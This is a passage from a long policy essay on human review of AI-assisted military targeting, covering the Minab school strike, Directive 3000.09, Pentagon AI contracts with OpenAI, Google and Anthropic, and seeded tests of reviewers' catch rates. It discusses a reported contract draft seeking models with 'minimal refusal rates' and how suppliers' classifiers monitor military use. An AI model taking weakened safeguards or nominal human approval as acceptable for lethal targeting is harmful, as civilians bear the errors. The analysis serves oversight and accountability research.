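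The duty also applies before the final approval. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use Israel's reported practice as a case study. They argue that the software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They reject the common assumption that these systems are harmless because they only assist people.

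The Israeli military disputes much of that reporting, but the argument doesn't depend on every detail. A reviewer who sees only the nominated buildings had no part in deciding which features marked them as suspicious. Wolf likewise argues that the duty covers choosing the method and the features used to identify targets. His example is a force that carefully establishes that a factory is military, then bombs from so high that its pilots can't tell that factory from civilian ones.

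### Can a force use its own speed as an excuse?

A commander who strikes 1,000 targets in a day might say that fuller checks were impossible at that pace. The Pentagon's manual says that the time available affects what precautions are possible. Modirzadeh (2025) describes how American and allied military lawyers are trying to restate the law so that it would be workable in a large war against an opponent such as China. In such a war, slow approvals could get soldiers killed, and forces might ignore rules they could not follow.

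According to the Lieber Institute article, the law allows fewer precautions when troops fire back at enemy artillery before it moves, as long as the commander acts in good faith. It requires more when a force plans strikes in advance, because more checking is feasible.

Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if AI makes a very fast pace normal, lawyers may start to judge reasonable conduct by that pace. They argue this would not release armed forces from their obligations. According to Shoker and Dorsey, technology can even raise the standard by making more precautions feasible. For example, if software can compare every target with a public map in seconds, a force will find it harder to excuse skipping that check.

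These are the views of scholars and military lawyers, not court rulings. But the wording of Article 57 supports the critics, because it applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it. Planners choose the pace, so they should also have to justify it.

### The moral crumple zone

Breaching the duty to verify is not necessarily a crime. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. Just Security considers a war crimes conviction for Minab unlikely because prosecutors would have to prove intent. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty, an offense in US military law, more realistic. Prosecutors would then have to identify an individual who neglected a duty, such as updating the record, but Just Security also describes the failure as systemic.

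The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island accident, where the operators took much of the blame.

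A target reviewer with a few minutes and an outdated target folder could be in the same position. The military's inquiry into Minab reportedly blamed a common human error. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that such a finding treats human error as separate from the software that shaped what people saw. The objection is fair, though the false entry was older than Maven. Punishing one analyst for it would not connect the databases or slow the pace of targeting.

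The last person in the chain doesn't always take the blame. For example, the US military found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. But clearing the crew does not by itself hold designers or commanders accountable for the failure.

Michael Santoro, a management professor, proposes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that responsibility extend to everyone who designs, buys, tests and deploys a system, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. This would be hard to do under existing military law, since the offense of dereliction covers only people subject to that law, and most software engineers are civilians.

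### The case for control before the strike

Santoro's main argument is against relying on a last-minute human veto for safety. He imagines soldiers with a report that links a white van to a threat. When they see a white van, they have to judge from its movements, timing and surroundings whether it is dangerous. He argues that if those cues are reliable enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldiers are relying on intuition while tired and under stress.

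Critics argue that combat is too varied for a model to learn. Santoro answers that if a situation is too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data, one rushed operator is unlikely to handle it well either. He wants leaders to decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid harming civilians. Otherwise each reviewer applies a personal threshold, and different shifts may reach different decisions about the same doubtful building.

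Santoro would keep people involved. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in the pattern of its targets. But he rejects relying mainly on an operator who has almost no time and no more information than the software.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green raises a similar concern about civilian government. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the promise of oversight helps governments justify using flawed algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval. An armed force could produce such evidence by measuring its reviewers' catch rate, though it would probably resist publishing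 the result.

DiNapoli (2026), a member of the US Army's legal corps, reaches a related conclusion in *The End of the Loop*. He objects that the phrase "human in the loop" draws attention away from earlier decisions, and he proposes human control at several stages of development and use.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes pass/fail tests to ensure that software does not recommend strikes where it can detect a protected emblem, such as a red cross. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that the system had been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The emblem test would not protect an ordinary school, which usually has no emblem.

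A limit on use could cover more cases. For example, the software could be set not to send any building for approval without an image from the past month. Such a rule would also spare a junior analyst from having to defy a commander. But commanders can also waive rules, as Israeli commanders reportedly did with the evidence requirement for Lavender.

Design-stage control also depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Shoker and Dorsey write that companies mostly test language models in controlled, static conditions, so the tests show little about how the models work when hurried people in a military hierarchy use them. They want tests of the whole system, including the data, the interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace. The Pentagon reports that new AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise, but Shoker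 and Dorsey note that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

### What experiments show about people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best broad evidence for Santoro's view. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

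| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

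People usually did better with AI help, but when the AI was already better than the person, adding the person usually made the results worse. Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

Two tasks from one study illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. For every 100 reviews, people must have overruled the AI wrongly four more times than they overruled it rightly. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. For every 100 pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

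In 2024, analysts were reportedly still much better than Maven at identifying objects. If the pattern held for targeting, human review would have helped then, but might reduce overall accuracy once the software overtook the analysts. The experiments also predate today's much stronger models, so AI may now be better than people at more of these tasks.

But overall accuracy is a poor test of a safeguard. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, approving everything gives 950 correct decisions, while the original reviewer makes only 885, so the reviewer makes the results worse by the meta-analysis's standard. Yet the reviewer stops 30 wrong targets and also rejects 95 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about three times as bad as a missed correct target.

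The experiments also varied widely in their results, and most did not involve anything like a target folder. They are good evidence against assuming that a human reviewer improves a system, but they don't show that armed forces should remove the reviewer.

### Why someone still has to judge the case at hand

Testers can't include every situation in a test. Suppose a school on a former military site turns up once in 3,000 targets. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen past targets would have a 72% chance of containing no such school. Testers could add such schools deliberately, but only if they had thought of the problem. Operators who watched for a change in the overall pattern of strikes would probably miss such a school too, because one among thousands would hardly change the pattern.

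By law, a building is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", which designers can't know months earlier. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) that software may inform such legally required decisions but must not replace human judgment.

Santoro's reply about unfamiliar situations also leaves out an advantage of refusing. A reviewer can refuse because the evidence is too weak, without working out what the white van is carrying. The law presumes that a school or another normally civilian building is civilian if its military use is in doubt. Engineers can also program software to hold back doubtful cases, but a case based on an outdated record may not register as doubtful.

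Both sides could accept Wolf's distinction between two kinds of review. The operator can look at the software's data and ask whether the answer seems right, or can check something the software has not used. Santoro's criticism applies mainly to the first kind. The second can catch errors the software could not, if the new evidence is relevant. The reported check that a Lavender target was male was of the second kind, but it was too weak to help much. A new image of the Minab school, however, could have exposed the error.

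An armed force could therefore let software apply fixed limits and reserve its reviewers for fresh evidence on doubtful cases. Researchers have barely tested this division of labor. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss.

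## What AI contracts promise about human oversight

Companies that sell AI to the US military also promise that people will stay in control of it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in early 2026 it set out to extend them to its classified networks. Such a contract could in principle secure more time for reviewers, better data or a right to refuse. Much of the wording relies on an older Pentagon policy, so the force of that wording depends on what the policy requires.

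### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the rules for weapons that can act without an operator. It chiefly requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security points out that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a force uses the weapon.

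That is a fair reason, since a Patriot crew has far less time than the planners of a strike on a warehouse. But because the phrase sets no minimum for any situation, nobody can use it to show that 20 seconds per target is too little, or that reviewers who catch 5% of errors catch too few.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. An autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption before it can be developed. CSIS was writing before the directive's 2023 revision, but Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon and had similar shortcomings. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*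 said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the official may have been describing practice. Just Security knew of no reports as of July 2026 that US forces had deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack.

The directive covers weapons, so most AI-assisted targeting is either outside its scope or a borderline case. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An officer who approves the top entry on the software's list has selected a target, whether or not they looked at the evidence. The directive also requires testing, training and displays that trained operators can understand, but only for weapon systems. According to Just Security, it is unclear where software that proposes courses of action to a commander would fit.

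On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon must then review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to be public. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum.

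Congress may end up defining the phrase. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, give operators adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also require the Pentagon to study how AI affects soldiers' skills. DOT&E, the test office that had criticized Patriot training, would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The House version was less specific, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

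### OpenAI's conditional ban

OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and published part of the text the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract is narrower, because it bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

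The ban therefore applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment and allows autonomous weapons that pass review. Read literally, the directive may never require "human control", so the ban would cover nothing unless another law or policy required it. If human control is read more broadly to include the appropriate level of human judgment, the ban would cover any autonomous weapon that leaves too little room for judgment, but the directive already forbids those.

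On either reading, the clause adds little to existing Pentagon policy, but it does give OpenAI grounds to complain under the contract if the Pentagon breaks its own rules.

OpenAI also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of February 2026, even if they later change. If so, loosening Directive 3000.09 would not change how the military may use OpenAI's models. Katrina Mulligan, who heads the company's national security partnerships, said that "applicable law" was meant to refer to the law at the time of signing.

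Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that OpenAI's published contract text doesn't freeze the law. Contracts meant to do so normally say so in an explicit clause, and OpenAI has published no such clause. The text gives the date of Directive 3000.09, but the date appears in a sentence about testing, which they think only describes current policy. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which involved savings banks whose contracts required them to follow all applicable statutes and regulations. In their account, the Supreme Court took that requirement to include laws passed later.

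Another of their main cases fits OpenAI's contract less well. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life. After Congress banned free passes in 1906, the Supreme Court refused to enforce the railroad's promise. The law in that case had become stricter, whereas the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will become looser. A customer can promise to keep to a stricter standard than the law demands without limiting what Congress may pass. So OpenAI could have asked for a fixed standard, though Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an explicit one would bind the government.

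Their reading of the published words is still more convincing. They quote Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who sees obeying Pentagon policy as the only real restriction beyond obeying the law, and the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". This is a practical problem because a rewrite of the directive has already been ordered.

### Whether a nominal approval would comply

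A model that ranks buildings for an officer isn't directing an autonomous weapon, so decision support falls outside the ban. The rest of the same sentence might cover decision support, because it bars the Pentagon from using the system to "assume other high-stakes decisions" if the same laws and policies require a person to approve them.

In the American procedure, a commander or a delegate approves the target list, so the clause probably forbids letting the model approve it. But if the model writes the list and the commander approves every line unread, the model hasn't assumed the decision in the ordinary sense of the words, because the commander gave the required approval. In the earlier example with 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, a reviewer who approved all 1,000 would satisfy the clause as fully as one who caught 30 of the errors.

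A lawyer could answer that a decision belongs to whoever really makes it. The artillery officer writing for the Lieber Institute made a similar argument about systems whose commands operators can't change. To win that argument, the lawyer would need evidence that reviewers rarely stopped wrong targets, but nothing in the published text requires anyone to collect it.

The contract also ties lawful use to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". For targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have published detailed steps for vetting and legal validation, which a court could take to be those protocols. Howard and Versweyveld say that no such protocols exist, which goes too far for targeting. The steps would still be a weak guarantee, because a commander can skip vetting and the Pentagon can rewrite them, as it did in April 2026.

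The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when announcing the deal that it included the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". Responsibility is much easier to guarantee than control, because the military can hold an officer responsible for a strike on a school even if the officer had two minutes to review the target and the folder listed the school as a barracks.

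### What OpenAI could see of a reviewer's work

OpenAI says it relies on technical control as well as the contract's wording, whereas other labs relied mainly on usage policies. The model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI operates the "safety stack" around it and can update the stack's classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers also take part. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

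These are advantages over a written promise, which a company cannot check, but they fit autonomous weapons better than target recommendations. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That is plausible for a drone that has to keep working after it loses radio contact. But the Tomahawks that hit the Minab school flew to coordinates that people had chosen beforehand, and a model in a data center could help choose coordinates. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the agreement as amended in March limits the models to "cloud networks", which wouldn't prevent their use in drawing up target lists.

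Suppose an intelligence officer gives the model records of 200 buildings and asks for the 50 most important. OpenAI's classifiers could examine the request and the answer. If the company kept logs, they might also show whether the officer asked for evidence against targeting any of the buildings and how soon the next request came, which would help identify a hurried review. But the approval would normally happen where the classifiers can't monitor it, such as in Maven or a commander's briefing. The classifiers also couldn't detect that one of the 50 was a school if every record they processed listed it as a naval facility.

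OpenAI's cleared staff could learn more, because the February 27 contract lets its engineers work in "combatant commands", the headquarters that run wars, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). An engineer in the operations center might notice that nobody opens the folders. But the engineers are there to help personnel set up and use the system. OpenAI describes its staff as "in the loop", yet it has published nothing that lets them stop a strike, measure how well reviewers work or report a careless review. And a military that approves targets carelessly but lawfully hasn't broken the contract, so OpenAI would have no grounds to end it.

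An AI supplier may not know whether its tools were used in a particular strike. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in the Minab strike, he said he did not know. OpenAI has arranged more access for itself, so it might be able to answer such a question, but it hasn't said that it could.

The June memorandum may also weaken OpenAI's control. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that the memorandum bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system in government use without federal approval. A new classifier that blocked a type of targeting request might count as degrading the system. OpenAI announced three months before the memorandum that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. It is unclear whether the announcement or the memorandum would prevail.

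A promise meant to limit surveillance could also help with the review of targets. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", won't use the service without a new agreement. Three of the four agencies that normally vet targets belong to the Pentagon: the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. If the exclusion covers all three, their analysts would not be checking a target with the same OpenAI model that helped propose it. They could still make the same mistakes as the model if both relied on the same database.

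### The released contracts and "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped obtain them and also published them. The documents cover the 2025 deals with all four companies, later amendments, and OpenAI's contract for classified networks.

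That contract has a section headed "System Oversight". The government blacked out all of it, so readers can't tell what rules on human review it contains, if any. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

The public parts of the 2025 deals are mostly about the models. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military uses and briefings on its missions. The companies forecast risks, join simulated exercises and brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, and Google gives seminars on "responsible AI". These exercises would be a good place to include targets known to be wrong and count how many the staff catch, but The Intercept mentions no plan to do so.

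The documents also include a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that bears on the model's own safeguards. It calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" that are designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

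The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives reasons for doubt. The Intercept's request covered only final documents, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A separate document both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version numbered P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed contract, then told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. In the February 27 contract, the text under the same heading is blacked out.

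According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for the phrase. The government has not released the final text, so it is unclear whether OpenAI accepted it.

The Pentagon's request was understandable, because the ordinary version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize air strikes and so can't serve as a targeting aid. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards".

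Minimizing a model's refusal rate is a poor goal because the rate doesn't distinguish refusals of lawful requests from refusals of unlawful ones. A count of vetoes is a poor measure of a human reviewer for the same reason. Suppose a staff makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them unlawful. A model that refuses only those 20 has a refusal rate of 2%, and so does a model that refuses 20 lawful requests and helps with all the unlawful ones. A contract could instead require the model to refuse few lawful requests and many unlawful ones.

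Even a model that was good at refusing harmful requests would do little to prevent wrong targets, because refusals depend on what the user asks for. A request to rank Iranian naval facilities looks the same whether or not one of them has become a school. Refusals can guard against some deliberate misuse, but the reviewer still has to find honest mistakes.

### Two readings of Google's clause

Google's agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks is known only from press reports of April 2026. According to these reports, the two agreed that Google's AI "should not be used" for autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement reportedly also gives Google no right to veto lawful government operations.

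This wording is arguably stronger than OpenAI's. It applies whether or not another policy requires human control, so the Pentagon couldn't escape it by rewriting Directive 3000.09. It names target selection, the stage where a model would most likely make mistakes. And "control" suggests that a person must be able to stop the process, while "oversight" alone might mean only watching it.

However, Google's contract says "should not", which may only express an expectation. Drafters who want to bind someone usually write "shall not" or "will not", as OpenAI's contract does. "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as it is in the directive, and without a veto Google would struggle to impose its own view of what is appropriate. "Including target selection" may also refer only to autonomous weapons that select their own targets. If so, the clause would not cover a list of targets that an officer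 approves, and OpenAI's ban doesn't cover one either.

The reported wording supports the weaker reading, at least on whether Google could enforce it. Google's lack of a veto is not conclusive, because a company that can't block an operation might still be able to complain or end the contract afterward. The full agreement may also define its terms. But under either reading, the Pentagon could call an officer's quick approval "appropriate human oversight and control", and the reported wording includes no test that could show otherwise.

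### Anthropic's red lines and the Pentagon's answer

Anthropic wanted to keep barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Talks between them failed in February 2026, and in early March the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and moved to stop using its products.

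The Pentagon did this under two separate laws, which led to two court cases, as a brief by Anthropic (2026) explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and blocked it permanently in August. Lin wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In Washington, an appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

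This may explain why a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, could say on September 3 that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Lin's ruling did not cover the second designation, although Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) presents Michael's statement as contradicting her. The ruling also did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude, as MeriTalk notes. By September 11 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

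The dispute had little to do with the quality of human review. Anthropic's red line covers fully autonomous weapons, and Claude was already part of Maven, where people approve the targets. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's proposed wording, an officer could still have spent only 20 seconds on each of Claude's suggestions before approving it.

The Pentagon's position is that only the law, and not a supplier, should limit what the military may do with AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use". In a speech quoted by Inside Government Contracts (2026), he said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The official who spoke to NOTUS added that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

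There is a good argument for this. Voters can remove a government and Congress can change the law, but software companies aren't elected. A supplier usually can't see the intelligence behind an operation, and a commander who needed its permission could lose a tool during a battle. Four suppliers might also impose four different sets of rules. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's AI plans, also worries about private companies deciding matters in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

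The argument works best against a company that wants to veto particular strikes. It is much weaker against a contract that would require the military to show how well its reviewers catch errors, since the government would still decide every strike. A contract limited to lawful uses already covers the duty to verify targets, but it gives no one outside the chain of command a way to find out whether reviewers meet that duty.

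AI suppliers now have less freedom to ask for proof of careful human review. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. Asking for such proof isn't obviously a limit on use, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic might not want to risk it.

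### How the clauses compare with what reviewers need

The table shows whether the public wording guarantees reviewers time, independent information, skill or the authority to refuse, and whether it requires anyone to measure the catch rate. OpenAI's blacked-out section on oversight and the unpublished parts of Google's agreement could contain more such terms.

| Wording | Time | Information | Skill | Authority | Measurement |
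|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No | No | No | Partly: people must be able to use their judgment | No |
| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons | No | No | No | Only where another rule requires human control | No |
| OpenAI: no assuming of high-stakes decisions | No | No | No | Formal approval only | No |
| OpenAI: testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems | No | No | No | No | Tests the system, with no mention of the reviewer |
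| OpenAI: safety stack and cleared staff | No | No | No | The company can block some uses, but reviewers gain no power | Might show some signs of haste, but no measurement promised |
| Google, as reported: "appropriate human oversight and control" | No | No | No | Perhaps, if "control" includes the power to refuse | No |
| Anthropic's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons | No | No | No | A person stays in the process | No |

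## How an oversight promise could be written and tested

None of the published clauses requires anyone to find out how many wrong targets reviewers stop, but the Pentagon and a supplier could write terms that do. The example terms below rely on seeded tests, in which testers slip a case whose correct answer they know into a reviewer's normal work. The numbers are invented and only show the form such terms might take.

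| Subject | Possible term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Reviewers catch at least 60% of errors overall and 50% of each listed type | Seeded wrong targets |
| False vetoes | Reviewers reject no more than 10% of correct targets | Seeded correct targets |
| Workload | No reviewer handles more than 32 targets in an eight-hour shift | Queue records |
| Independent evidence | Every building has a recent source that played no part in the recommendation | Source list in the folder |
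| Logs | The system records what the reviewer opened and for how long, every override, and what the target turned out to be | An outside auditor's samples |
| Training | Reviewers pass a test on unfamiliar cases before they start and every six months | Test scores |
| Slowing and stopping | The force halves its daily targets if reviewers catch fewer than 50 of 100 seeded errors, and stops striking AI-recommended buildings if they catch fewer than 40 | Seeded tests and strike records |

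The minimum catch rate should depend on how many wrong targets the force is prepared to strike. In the earlier example, with 5% of recommendations wrong, a catch rate of 60% left an error rate of 2.3% among approved targets. Getting that below 1% would take a catch rate of about 83%, or about 92% if 10% of the software's recommendations were wrong. So the contract has to cover the software's error rate too, because otherwise reviewers could meet the minimum while more wrong targets got through.

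Each type of error needs its own minimum detection rate because an overall rate can hide a type that reviewers rarely catch. Reviewers who caught 60 of 70 mislabeled vehicles and none of 30 outdated records would still score 60% overall.

The contract also has to define "independent". A second database that copied its entry from the first wouldn't count, but a new satellite image would.

Logs can show that a reviewer approved a target 20 seconds after opening the folder, or never opened the latest image, though they can't prove that the reviewer was thinking. They should include what investigators later learn about vetoed targets as well as struck ones. Otherwise a commander hears about the targets lost to vetoes but not about the mistakes those vetoes prevented.

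Slowing down is a sensible first response to a falling catch rate. In the earlier time formula, which uses invented values, halving the number of targets would raise the catch rate from 56% to 72%. A good unit would also rarely fall below the first limit by chance. A unit with a true catch rate of 60% would catch fewer than 50 errors in only about 2% of batches of 100 seeded errors, while a unit whose rate had fallen to 40% would do so in 97%.

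### What airports learned from artificial threats

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to raise the alarm, a message reveals that the threat was artificial or reports that the screener missed it. Supervisors get a running score, and screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

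The scores can also reveal problems with working conditions. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used them at an Australian airport and found that screeners missed more threats as a session went on when bags arrived quickly. An armed force could use the scores to find the workload at which the catch rate starts to fall, and set its limit on cases per reviewer there.

The method has known weaknesses. Screeners may come to recognize pictures they have seen before, or notice that a threat looks pasted in. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), who studied whether the scores can measure individual screeners, recommended pooling a lot of data and using a large library of representative threats. They also warned that some images are much harder than others, so two screeners with the same score may not be equally good.

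A good score on X-ray images doesn't guarantee a secure checkpoint either. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered body scanners and searches as well as X-ray images. An equivalent test for targeting would follow a wrong nomination through analysts, lawyers and the commander to see whether anyone stopped it. An armed force would need to test both individual reviewers and the whole process, because a reviewer may catch an error and then be overruled.

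### Writing a seeded target

A seeded target would be a whole folder rather than a single picture. Testers could mislabel a vehicle, remove a warning about a nearby clinic, or summarize an uncertain report as fact.

Outdated records are harder to imitate. To test whether reviewers look beyond the target folder, testers need a site that the database lists as military but other sources show to be civilian. An invented building has no satellite history or website, so the best test cases are real sites that have changed use. Any bad record that staff find while updating the database could be used to test reviewers who haven't seen it.

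Testers should also seed correct targets, meaning old ones whose identity investigators have confirmed, to measure the false-veto rate. Testers can't measure it from ordinary vetoes, because nobody yet knows which of those targets were correct. Seeding correct targets would also mean that reviewers who rejected everything that looked like a test did badly.

Adding 20 wrong targets a day to a queue of 1,000 that already contains 50 would raise the share of errors from 5% to about 7%. People miss fewer of the things they are searching for when those things are more common, so the reviewers might get better at catching errors. A week-long test would then overstate how well they normally perform, but a permanent one would not, because the higher share of errors would be part of their normal work.

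### How many cases a test needs

For a catch rate C measured on n seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

C ± 1.96 × √(C × (1 − C) ÷ n)

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors in a test, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 50% to 70%. With four times as many cases and the same catch rate, the interval is half as wide, from about 55% to 65%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points requires about 370 cases, and doing this separately for five types of error requires about 1,850.

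With 20 seeded errors a day, a staff handling 1,000 targets a day would see 100 of them in five days. At the same rate, a single reviewer who sees 33 targets per shift would need about 150 shifts. Seeded tests can therefore monitor a unit week by week, but they are too slow to show much about an individual unless that person performs very poorly. The airport investigators needed only 70 attempts to show very poor performance, because catching 3 of 70 puts the true detection rate between about 1% and 12%.

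The contract also has to specify how certain the result must be. Suppose reviewers must catch more than 50% of one type of error, and the force has to show this with 95% confidence. They would have to catch at least 59 errors in a test of 100, or 217 in a test of 400. A unit with a true catch rate of 60% would pass the shorter test only about 62% of the time, but the longer one 99% of the time. A test with too few cases would therefore fail many units that exceed the minimum.

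These calculations assume 100 different folders. If ten reviewers judge the same ten folders, they give 100 answers, but all ten can misjudge the same difficult folder, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

Testers can't seed errors that nobody has thought of. To look for them, an outside team could thoroughly investigate a random sample of approved targets before the strikes, using new evidence. If the team found that five of 200 sampled targets (2.5%) were wrong, it could estimate the true error rate at between about 1% and 6%, and it would also prevent five wrong strikes.

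### Keeping a false target from being struck

A seeded target could kill people if it were mistaken for a real one and attacked, whereas an airport screener who misses an artificial bomb endangers nobody. With 20 seeded errors a day and a catch rate of 60%, reviewers would approve eight false targets a day, or about 2,900 a year, and the test would need a safeguard that stops every one of them.

The simplest precaution, which airports use, is for the software to reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides and remove the folder before anyone else receives it. Seeded folders should also lack the coordinates that weapons need, even if the reviewer sees a location on the map. The software that plans strikes could also accept only targets on a separately signed list, which the testers cannot sign. If that software can't confirm that a target is real, it should hold the target back.

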